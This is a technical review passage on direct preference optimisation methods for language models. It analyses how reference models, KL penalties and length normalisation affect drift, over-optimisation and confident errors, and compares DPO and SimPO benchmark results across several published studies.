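Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, tested the harmonic and summed losses on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 5,000 training pairs each from UltraFeedback and the safety dataset SafeRLHF, and repeated the runs on three random samples for UltraFeedback and five for SafeRLHF.

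Wu and Echarghaoui mainly wanted a better way to set the shares. Le and colleagues had set each reference's share for a pair in proportion to the size of its margin, ignoring the sign. Swapping the two responses leaves these shares unchanged, so they don't depend on the label of the pair being trained on, contrary to Wu and Echarghaoui's objection. The more serious fault is that a confident reference gets a large share even when it is wrong. In these experiments, Phi-3-Medium was the most confident reference and the least accurate, and weighting by confidence gave it most of the influence.

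Their alternatives included shares based on each reference's accuracy on held-out pairs and a scheme that picks one reference per batch, favouring those that have recently improved the policy. All of these beat the original shares on SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback, the original shares caused numerical failures within five batches. Accuracy-based shares with the summed loss did best.

Ordinary DPO with one reference did better still. On SafeRLHF, each of the seven references except Phi-3 gave higher accuracy alone than any combination did. The same was true on UltraFeedback, except that the combination using accuracy-based shares with the summed loss had a small lead, which was within the margin of error. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that a reference mainly keeps the policy's text coherent and that the preference data supplies nearly everything else, so one reference is enough and it hardly matters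 which.

The experiment can't support such a general conclusion. It measures how accurately the policy ranks held-out pairs by average log-probability per token, and this accuracy can keep rising while answers get worse. The losses also use length-normalised margins with β = 0.1, whereas other researchers use values of 2.5 to 10 with such margins. At β = 0.1, a reference that favours the preferred response by 0.3 per token changes a pair's initial gradient weight by less than 0.01. Swapping references therefore barely changes the training unless one of them has extreme margins, as Phi-3 may have had. By contrast, in Liu and colleagues' runs with β = 1 and unnormalised margins, replacing the Mistral reference with the Llama one lowered mistral-7b's win rate from 20.25 to 9.59.

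## Does the loss keep the policy close to its reference?

The case for using the SFT model as the reference assumes that the DPO loss keeps the policy near it. The loss has the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective, but only if the true preference probabilities are known for enough pairs to connect all the responses. Training has only single labels for a tiny sample of pairs, and with such data the loss alone does very little to limit how far the policy can move.

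### Only the difference within a pair counts

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin $\Delta_\theta$, so adding the same amount to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. Both responses could therefore become a thousand times less probable without changing the loss. Probabilities sum to 1, so the probability removed from these two responses must go to others.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Judges preferred A to B, and nobody compared C with anything.

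| | A | B | C | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.79 |

Both policies make A nine times as probable as B, so they have the same DPO loss at every β, although Policy 2 is much further from the reference and nearly always answers with C. Policy 2 is also consistent with the derivation of DPO, because it is the best policy for a reward that is 3.8β higher for C than for A, and the preference data contains no evidence against such a reward.

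Razin and colleagues, in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred response becomes less probable even as its margin grows. The loss allows this but doesn't require it. If a model stored a separate score for each response, a gradient step on this pair would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, so A's probability would always go up. A real language model computes all three scores with the same parameters, so when A and B share much of their wording, a step that lowers B can easily lower A too.

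Such drops are common in practice. Liu and colleagues found that DPO lowered token probabilities in general, as an earlier section described. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model using SimPO and saw extreme drops in likelihood at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Larger target margins made the drops worse.

No choice of offset prevents displacement, whether the offset comes from the SFT reference, SimPO's γ or a blend of the two. The offset is a fixed number for each pair, so the preference loss stays the same when the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount (or, with length normalisation, by the same amount per token). The supervised term in CPO and ORPO does work against displacement, because it depends on the preferred response's own probability.

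### Responses that no judge compared

Song and colleagues (2024) treat this as a problem of coverage. If the comparisons covered everything the policy might generate, fitting them would determine the policy. Otherwise, a policy can fit every pair and still move probability to responses absent from the data. In the example, comparing C with A would be enough to determine the policy. If judges split evenly between them, the best policy keeps the reference's ratio of C to A, and the probabilities become 0.75, 0.08 and 0.17. For a language model, no dataset can come close to covering all possible responses.

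To fix this, they keep the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and add a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples, which need no labels. During training, the developer draws responses from the current policy, scores them under both models and averages $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Nine in ten samples from Policy 2 would be C, each with a log-ratio of 2.2, so the penalty would be large.

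The gradient of this penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The log-ratio has to appear as a weight on the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$. That gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so treating the samples as fixed data and minimising their log-ratios would have no effect on average. RLHF already applies its penalty to fresh samples in this way. DPO doesn't generate text during training, so it loses this penalty. Restoring it also means keeping the reference model available, since stored scores for the recorded pairs don't cover new text.

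*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2025) proposes a different penalty. As Çağatan and Akgün summarise it, the method replaces DPO's logarithm with a form based on the chi-squared divergence, to make the policy more cautious where evidence is thin. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

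KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so chi-squared grows far faster when a policy favours text that is improbable under the reference. In the example, chi-squared is 0.58 for Policy 1 and 7.1 for Policy 2. If training raises a whole response's log-probability by 50, the log-ratio is 50 and the ratio is about 5 × 10²¹.

Adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty and repeating DPO's derivation gives the implicit reward

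$$\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The extra term makes a rise in probability count for more, so a smaller rise is enough to fit a preference. But when both responses have become less probable than under the reference, the term lies between 0 and 1 and has little effect. The loss still uses only the two recorded responses, so it doesn't rule out a policy like Policy 2. A guarantee needs further assumptions about the policies and the data. The published one requires the data to cover the responses of the good policy one hopes to match, which is a much weaker requirement than covering all responses. Çağatan and Akgün say they couldn't reproduce the method's results.

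Wu and colleagues claim that AlphaDPO controls KL divergence without any sampling. They compare its extra term $M$ with the margin in an earlier method, token-level DPO, which measures divergence along each response. At every position $t$, that method averages the log-ratio of reference to policy over all the tokens the reference might have produced next, which gives a KL divergence. With $q_t^{\text{ref}}$ and $q_t^{\theta}$ for the two models' next-token distributions at that position, the comparison rests on

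$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t^{\text{ref}} \,\|\, q_t^{\theta}\big) \approx \sum_t \log \frac{q_t^{\text{ref}}(y_t)}{q_t^{\theta}(y_t)}.$$

The sum on the right is the log-ratio of reference to policy for the whole response.

The step marked "≈" assumes that each average can be replaced with the value for the one token that appears in the response. Suppose the reference gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence at that position is 0.22, but the approximation gives −0.47 if the response contains the first token and +0.92 if it contains the second. A KL divergence can't be negative. The errors would average out over responses drawn from the reference, but here the labels determine which response is preferred and which is rejected, and training pushes their ratios in opposite directions. So the lemma doesn't establish that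 AlphaDPO limits drift. AlphaDPO's targets also rise for the pairs on which the policy has gained most over the SFT model, which would tend to encourage further drift.

### Labels that all point the same way

Even on the recorded pairs, the DPO loss may not keep the policy close to its reference. The gain in margin that minimises the loss is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of judges who prefer $y_w$. This is finite only if some judges disagree. Most datasets record one judgement per pair, so unless other data contradicts that judgement, $p$ is effectively 1 and the optimal gain is infinite.

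Azar and colleagues made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). The best policy gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, because infinity divided by 0.01 or by 10 is still infinity. RLHF is less prone to this problem in practice because it fits a separate reward model first. That model usually underfits, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can balance them.

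With one-sided labels, then, the policy stays near its reference only because training stops. β does affect how quickly it leaves. As a rough model, suppose the gained margin $D$ grows in proportion to the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = c\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D).$$

Once $\beta D$ is well above zero, the solution is close to $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(c\beta^2 t)$. Each doubling of the training time then adds about $0.69/\beta$ to the margin, or about 7 when β = 0.1 and 69 when β = 0.01. A larger β slows this late drift but doesn't stop it.

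Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with a squared one:

$$\left(D - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Even when every label agrees, the best gain is now $\frac{1}{2\beta}$, which is 5 at β = 0.1. This prevents infinite margins, but it doesn't seem to prevent drift. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimisation, where answers get worse while the training objective keeps improving. According to Çağatan and Akgün, Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO degraded at higher KL divergence much as DPO and RLHF do, across model sizes. In direct alignment, the decline can begin before the first epoch ends.

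The three-response example helps explain IPO's failure. Policy 2 has a gained margin of only 2.2, so a finite target for the margin wouldn't exclude it. Limiting the margin doesn't limit how much probability moves to other responses.

### Ten epochs of DPO

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) connect unlimited margins with confident hallucination. They count an answer as a confident error when it is wrong and the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. On 22,267 factual questions, five chat models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their pretrained base models. For Mistral-7B, the count rose from 97 to 1,366. The comparison covers all post-training, including SFT, so it can't isolate the effect of DPO.

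The theorem concerns a preference pair about a fact the model doesn't know. The DPO loss keeps falling as $D$ grows, however large $D$ already is, so training always pushes the margin up. This is correct, but it repeats the one-sided-label argument, and the slope is the same for facts the model knows. A larger margin between two recorded responses also needn't make the model more confident in the answer it generates, because the margin can grow just from the rejected response becoming less probable.

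The experiments give better evidence than the theorem. Huang and colleagues capped $\beta D$ inside the loss at 3.8, or lower when the reference model was uncertain, so a pair above its cap had no further effect. They trained Mistral-7B for ten epochs with and without the cap.

| Epochs | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
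| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The starting checkpoint made 1,615 confident errors. One epoch of DPO added 15, and eight epochs added almost 800. This fits the argument that the policy stays close to its reference mainly because training stops early. The cap matters little at first because an ordinary DPO pair with $\beta D = 3.8$ has a gradient weight of only 0.022, and updates that small need many passes through the data to do much damage.

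Qwen3-8B did not show this runaway growth in confidence, and the cap made almost no difference to it. Huang and colleagues also trained a model with SimPO, which uses no reference policy. That model made 1,687 confident errors and had an accuracy of 45.4%, which they take as confirmation that the reference is a stabilising anchor. But the result supports their claim only slightly, because DPO made about as many confident errors after one epoch and far more after eight.

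### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF only under a condition?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation of DPO implicitly assumes that the best policy under RLHF gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. That policy's margin, $\Delta^*$, is the reference margin plus the difference in reward divided by β, so it is negative if the reference favours the rejected response strongly enough. By their theorem, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if $\Delta^*$ is positive for every pair in the data.

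Both directions of the theorem fail a simple check. In the earlier example, with β = 0.1, 70% agreement among judges and a reference margin of −20, RLHF's best margin is −11.5, so the condition fails. But the DPO loss, averaged over the judges, also reaches its minimum at −11.5. The two objectives therefore agree exactly, even though both leave the pair in the wrong order.

Now suppose the reference margin is +20. RLHF's best margin is +28.5, so the condition holds. If the dataset records only the majority's choice, DPO's best margin is infinite, and the two objectives have different optima. The difference comes from one-sided labels, whatever the sign of the margin. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that DPO's algebra works whatever the sign of the best margin. They claim the objectives differ because DPO's optimum is infinite, but that is equally true of pairs that meet their condition.

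They are right that the KL-penalised objective itself can prefer the rejected response. This drawback comes from having a reference at all, so RLHF with an explicit reward model shares it. Premature satisfaction occurs in their "undesirable" region, where the policy has improved on the reference but still ranks the pair wrongly. DPO's gradient weakens there but doesn't vanish.

How often the condition fails depends heavily on β. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues report failures on 45.5% of pairs. The reference margins have a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term averages only 0.20, so the failures are in effect the pairs with a negative reference margin. At this β, an average of 0.20 would also mean that judges agree just 50.5% of the time on a typical pair, which suggests that the reward scores aren't on the Bradley-Terry scale. If reference margins are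 normally distributed with the reported standard deviation and 70% of judges agree on each pair, the failure rate would be about 39% at β = 0.1 and 3% at β = 0.01. Several of the tuned DPO runs in earlier sections used β = 0.01.

The proposed remedy adds a reference-dependent margin to DPO's offset:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

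Yang and colleagues call their method constrained preference optimisation (CPO), the same abbreviation as the older contrastive method. The formula as printed can't apply to whole responses. A response with a log-probability of −100 has $1/\pi_{\text{ref}} \approx 3 \times 10^{43}$, so at their setting of γ = 0.25 every pair would keep a gradient weight of 1 throughout training. Presumably the code uses a rescaled probability. If it used the geometric mean per token, the extra margin would vary only modestly between pairs, and would be 0.83 when both responses had a mean of 0.6.

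They also tested the theory with a deliberately damaged reference. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0, while the constrained loss reached 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3. So an added margin helps a great deal when the reference has been trained on rejected responses. A SimPO run from the same starting points would have shown whether the reference margin still contributed anything.

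Another of their experiments is evidence against their explanation. They clipped negative reference margins to zero, as Hybrid-DPO does, which removes the negative targets they blame. With an undamaged reference, the clipped version scored 23.9 and the constrained loss scored 34.0. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something else, possibly a larger effective margin on all pairs.

### Without a reference, the pull is toward randomness

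Deleting the reference doesn't remove the KL penalty from the theory. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss with no reference and no margin, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)$, corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The proof follows DPO's derivation but omits the reference. The best policy is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, so the reward is $\beta\log\pi^*(y \mid x) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The $Z(x)$ term cancels within each pair, and the Bradley-Terry model then gives the loss.

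An entropy bonus is a KL penalty in another form. If there are $N$ possible responses and $U$ gives each of them probability $1/N$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, U) = \log N - H(\pi).$$

Maximising entropy therefore means staying close to $U$, the uniform distribution over responses, which exists only if response length is capped. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 times as many strings of 101 tokens as of 100, so a response drawn from $U$ would almost certainly be gibberish of the maximum permitted length. The objective does not reward fluency on text outside the data. A policy trained this way remains fluent because it starts as the SFT model and doesn't move far enough to lose its fluency.

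Çağatan and Akgün extend the result to SimPO, but they say that length normalisation and the target margin, both practical additions, don't follow from the entropy objective. Dividing by length also stops $Z(x)$ from cancelling, just as it does in DPO. The proof therefore covers the preference part of the older CPO loss exactly but SimPO only in part.

### Testing the entropy bonus

If maximum entropy is the theory behind reference-free training, it should also work in ordinary reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Akgün tested this with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. The policies generated new summaries during training, and a learned reward model scored them. One set of runs used the usual KL penalty, which subtracts β times the log-ratio of policy to reference from each summary's reward. The other used a length-normalised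 entropy bonus, which subtracts $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ instead.

The KL runs trained stably at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but the entropy runs over-optimised the reward model at that rate, whatever the size of the bonus. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ made the 1-billion model stable and better than its SFT model, but it did about as well with no bonus. The 6.9-billion model was also stable at that rate. The 2.8-billion model failed with all six sizes of bonus, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat its SFT model.

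The entropy bonus shrank over time in the stable 1-billion runs and grew in the failing ones. Çağatan and Akgün attribute this difference to how the KL penalty and the entropy bonus respond when the policy drifts from the reference. The KL penalty rises and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus instead increases whenever the policy's text becomes less probable, so drifting can improve the objective. The entropy bonus could also be described as pulling the policy toward random text rather than toward the reference.

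They tried two further changes to find the cause. PPO-style training clips each update to limit its size, and for the 2.8-billion-parameter model they tightened the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001. The KL divergence between successive policies still increased, and the model still over-optimised. They then penalised entropy instead of rewarding it. This stabilised the 1-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for two of the six coefficients, and one of those two gave win rates competitive with the KL penalty. No coefficient worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The entropy term therefore contributes to the failure, but penalising entropy does not reliably prevent it.

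The comparison is limited because the two penalties differ in strength. The KL penalty uses β = 0.05 on a log-ratio summed over the whole summary. For a summary at the limit of 53 tokens, that equals a coefficient of 2.65 on the per-token average, while the largest entropy coefficient is 0.5. So the experiments show that a weak entropy bonus doesn't replace a fairly strong KL penalty. They don't test a stronger bonus, which seems unlikely to help because entropy rose in the runs that failed.

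Each configuration also ran only once. It is odd that the middle-sized model was the unstable one, and Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that chance may be partly responsible. Still, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models reached, without immediate collapse, levels of KL divergence that coincided with severe over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion model, so a given KL divergence doesn't indicate the same degree of over-optimisation in every model.

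### How SimPO gets by without one

SimPO nevertheless works well on recorded pairs, partly because it never samples from the policy. In online training, if the policy generates text that the reward model wrongly scores highly, the next update reinforces that text and the policy generates more of it. Training on a fixed dataset has no such feedback loop. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the three-response example shows that training on fixed data can still move probability to responses outside the dataset.

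The learning rate seems to matter as much. Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1-billion Pythia model on TL;DR pairs with SimPO and found over-optimisation at 10⁻⁶, a rate known to suit DPO, for every γ they tried from 0 to 2. SimPO did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷, and they describe a low learning rate as a kind of anchor. On this small model, the reference appears to allow a learning rate about five times as high. That advantage may not carry over to larger models, since one of SimPO's published Llama-3 settings uses a higher rate than the DPO run it is compared with. Raising the rate also did damage in Meng and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, where doubling it improved chat scores but destroyed much of the model's ability in mathematics.

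Çağatan and Akgün also suggest that SimPO's γ stands in for the reference margin. When they plotted DPO's reference margins during training of the 1-billion-parameter model, the margins stayed within a fairly narrow range. If the margins are nearly constant, replacing them with a constant loses little. In that case, the reference provided a bounded margin but little control over the policy's distribution.

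The plot can't show this, however, because each point is an average over a batch. Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 46.7 across pairs on Llama-3. With that spread, averages over batches of 64 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 6, so individual margins could vary widely even when the batch averages stay within a narrow band. TL;DR summaries are much shorter than chat answers, so their margins probably vary less, but we would need the margins of individual pairs to see how much less.

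## What the benchmark comparisons show

The DPO loss does little by itself to keep the policy near its reference, so the main reason to choose one kind of offset over another is that it trains better models. SimPO usually scores higher than DPO in published comparisons, but the size of its lead depends on the starting model, the measure and the judge.

### DPO and SimPO on the same model

Four groups trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both losses on UltraFeedback prompts and used GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval 2 judge. In every run, they sampled responses from the model itself and used a reward model, either PairRM or the stronger ArmoRM, to choose the preference pairs. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate, and "raw" is the win rate without length control.

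| Source | Reward model | Epochs | DPO, LC | SimPO, LC | DPO, raw | SimPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | PairRM | 1 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 37.9 | 40.5 |
| Meng and colleagues | ArmoRM | 1 | 48.2 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | presumably PairRM | 1 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | ArmoRM | 1 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| *RainbowPO* | ArmoRM | 1 | 37.95 | 47.96 | 37.36 | 41.17 |
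| *RainbowPO* | ArmoRM | 3 | 43.65 | 48.40 | 43.94 | 44.57 |
| Yuan and colleagues | unspecified | 1 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 41.3 | 43.1 |

SimPO has a higher length-controlled score than DPO in all seven rows, by 5.3 points on average. Its average lead in raw win rate is only 1.1 points, so about four fifths of the advantage comes from the correction for length. SimPO's answers were 11% shorter than DPO's in Meng and colleagues' ArmoRM runs, and 13% and 19% shorter in the two *RainbowPO* comparisons. On this model, SimPO wins about as often as DPO but with shorter answers, which is a narrower advantage than the length-controlled scores suggest.

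The seven rows are not independent tests. Yuan and colleagues used some of the trained models released by Meng and colleagues, so parts of their comparison may be new evaluations of those models.

### Scores for the same method

The same method's scores vary more between papers than DPO's and SimPO's scores differ within a paper. With ArmoRM and one epoch, DPO scored 37.95, 48.2 and 51.9 in three papers, a range of 14 points, compared with 7.6 for SimPO. The best DPO score is higher than five of the seven SimPO scores in the table, so comparing DPO from one paper with SimPO from another could easily reverse the ranking.

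Some of the variation has nothing to do with preference training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training scored 26.0 in Meng and colleagues' evaluation, 24.0 in Wu and colleagues' and 22.92 in *RainbowPO*. Wu and colleagues had to rerun SimPO because updates to the public models meant the original results no longer directly applied. Their paper also gives two sets of scores for DPO on the ArmoRM data. The length-controlled score is 51.9 in one table and 51.1 in another, and the raw score is 50.8 in the first and 53.3 in the second.

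Mistral-7B-Instruct is a more striking case because three groups used the same released preference pairs. DPO scored 26.8, 20.3 and 35.1 on it, while SimPO scored 32.1, 30.2 and 38.4. On both models the DPO scores vary almost twice as much as the SimPO scores, possibly because researchers tune a DPO baseline less carefully than the method they compare with it.

The choice of training pairs also matters more than the choice between these losses. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, DPO gained 7.9 points and SimPO gained 9.0. The gap between the two losses was smaller, at 4.4 points before the change and 5.5 after.

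### Separating length normalisation from the reference

SimPO differs from DPO by normalising by length and using a constant instead of a reference margin. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues report results for SimPO trained without length normalisation, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with the DPO scores from the same appendix.

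| Starting model | DPO | SimPO without normalisation | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.2 | 42.4 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM data | 51.1 | 49.2 | 55.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.3 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.2 | 71.2 | 72.4 |

In the second column of scores, a constant replaces the reference margin, and the third column adds normalisation. Replacing the margin changed the score by +2.2, −1.9 and +1.0 on the two Llama-3 datasets and Gemma, an average of about +0.4. Normalisation then added 1.4, 6.4 and 1.2.

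Mistral-7B shows the opposite pattern: the whole gain comes from changing the offset. But the DPO run there looks faulty, since it raised the untrained model's score only from 19.0 to 20.3, and the other two groups got much better results from DPO on the same pairs.

The Mistral result also conflicts with Meng and colleagues' ablation, in which the same model lost 13 points without normalisation. The length correction doesn't explain the discrepancy, because Meng and colleagues' raw win rate fell just as sharply and their model's answers became slightly shorter. The two groups may have used different values of β. A value that suits per-token averages is hundreds of times larger than the usual value for totals. However, Liu and colleagues' reference-free loss also used totals and did best at β = 100.

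The complementary test, adding normalisation to DPO, raised the length-controlled scores of both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Meng and colleagues' base Mistral model, but not that of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The raw win rates are less favourable. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained only 0.1 points in *RainbowPO*, and the base Mistral model rose from 12.5 to 17.7 but remained below SimPO's 20.8.

Together, these experiments suggest that normalisation accounts for much of SimPO's lead in several setups, but they do not give a stable estimate of how much. Each result comes from a single run, and the Mistral-7B-Instruct results show effects in opposite directions.

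### Unequal searches for good settings

Researchers also searched more settings for SimPO than for DPO. Meng and colleagues list 12 combinations for DPO (three values of β and four learning rates) and 48 for SimPO (two values of β, six of γ and the same four learning rates). Wu and colleagues list 12 combinations for DPO and 96 for SimPO.

A larger search can raise the best score by chance alone. If all the settings were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the best of 96 scores would exceed the best of 12 by about 0.6 points on average. That is much less than SimPO's lead, but a larger search can also find better settings. Neither search tried a β below 0.01 for DPO, and Pan and colleagues got their best results with 0.005 in two of their four setups.

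Yuan and colleagues tuned the methods more evenly, trying two learning rates and two values of β for each, and SimPO still led by 5.1 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But they chose the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, and Kruzhilov's experiments showed that runs with different values of β can reach nearly the same held-out loss while producing models of very different quality.

With the wider hyperparameter search described earlier, Pan and colleagues found DPO slightly ahead of SimPO on released chat models but not on their own SFT models. Tuning DPO therefore seems able to close the gap in some setups but not all.

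### One epoch or three

In *RainbowPO*, SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO fell from 10.0 points to 4.8 when training increased from one epoch to three, because DPO improved much more than SimPO. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the settings further for the longer runs, so the extra epochs may not account for all of the change.

Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three epochs in preliminary experiments and found that one was generally best for all methods. They used one epoch in their main comparison, and most later groups did the same. If *RainbowPO* is right about DPO, these comparisons underestimate how well DPO performs.

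The result can also count in favour of SimPO, which scored 47.96 after one epoch, more than DPO scored after three. Extra epochs can do harm too, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where DPO made more confident factual errors after three epochs than after one.

### The starting model and its data

SimPO leads DPO more consistently on weaker models. The table gives its average lead, in points, for the one-epoch runs by Meng, Wu, Yuan and their colleagues. A negative number means DPO scored higher.

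| Starting model | Comparisons | AlpacaEval 2, LC | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, base setup | 4 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat model | 1 | 2.0 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B, chat model | 1 | 1.7 | −2.8 | −1.6 |

In the base setup, SimPO leads on all three measures, so shorter answers can't fully explain its advantage. On Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo, it leads only after the correction for length. Each of these two results is a single comparison with a gap close to the sampling error, but they continue the trend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Qwen-2.5-7B fits the trend less closely, since SimPO leads by 5.8 points in length-controlled win rate and 5.0 on Arena-Hard but trails by 0.2 in raw win rate.

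Training a model on its own samples is not enough to remove SimPO's lead. The chat models trained on pairs of their own samples, while in the base setup other models wrote the responses, and the paired responses often differ greatly in length. Yet SimPO's lead on Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of the chat models, is as large as in the base setup.

The quality of the starting model may matter more. Before preference training, the base-setup models scored 6 to 8 on AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B-Instruct 17 to 19, Llama-3-8B-Instruct 23 to 26 and Gemma-2-9B 48.7. Meng and colleagues observe that a strong starting model and better preference data reduce the differences between methods. This may be because a better starting model is also a better reference, so comparing against it holds DPO back less. The two base-setup models were trained on the same preference pairs, but their starting scores were too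 similar to test this explanation.

### Other judges

*RainbowPO* also used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge the same trained models, which shows how much the ranking depends on using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. After one epoch, SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO was 6.5 points with Llama and 10.0 with GPT-4 Turbo. After three epochs, the lead was 0.8 points with Llama and 4.8 with GPT-4 Turbo, and DPO had the higher raw win rate with Llama, at 58.2 against SimPO's 56.5.

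With three epochs of training, SimPO is clearly ahead of DPO under one judge and almost level with it under the other. The two judges agree with people about equally often, so there is no strong reason to discard either result.

Human judgements of these trained models are scarce. Meng and colleagues entered their SimPO version of Gemma-2-9B in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. It ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original model, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This is good evidence that SimPO training improved the model for real users, but not that SimPO is better than DPO, because Meng and colleagues report no comparable entry for a DPO version.

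### Re-running the blend and the moving reference

Yuan and colleagues trained models with DPO, SimPO and several newer methods under one recipe, the broadest such re-run so far. All models trained for one epoch, and the scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | RainbowPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 32.8 |
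| Mistral-7B instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 30.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Average | 30.7 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 39.0 |

SimPO has no reference model, TR-DPO updates its reference model during training, and RainbowPO uses a fixed blend, yet their averages are within 0.6 points of each other. All three beat ordinary DPO by more than 4 points. The ranking among the three changes from model to model, and gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out in the averages.

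RainbowPO's 46.7 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is 5 points below the 51.66 that Zhao and colleagues reported. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of epochs, because Zhao and colleagues' one-epoch model scored 48.08. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, RainbowPO scored lower than SimPO: 35.7 against 38.4 with length correction, and 33.9 against 40.0 without it. Zhao and colleagues had developed the method only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yuan and colleagues list a search over β and the learning rate but not the blend weight, so a better blend for Mistral may exist.

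The re-run strengthens the evidence for TR-DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues had reported a gain of about 9 points over DPO on Llama-3-8B in the base setup, but they took the DPO scores from another paper. Against the re-run's DPO baseline, the gain was still 7.5 points. The gains on the two Mistral models were much smaller, at 2.3 and 1.4 points.

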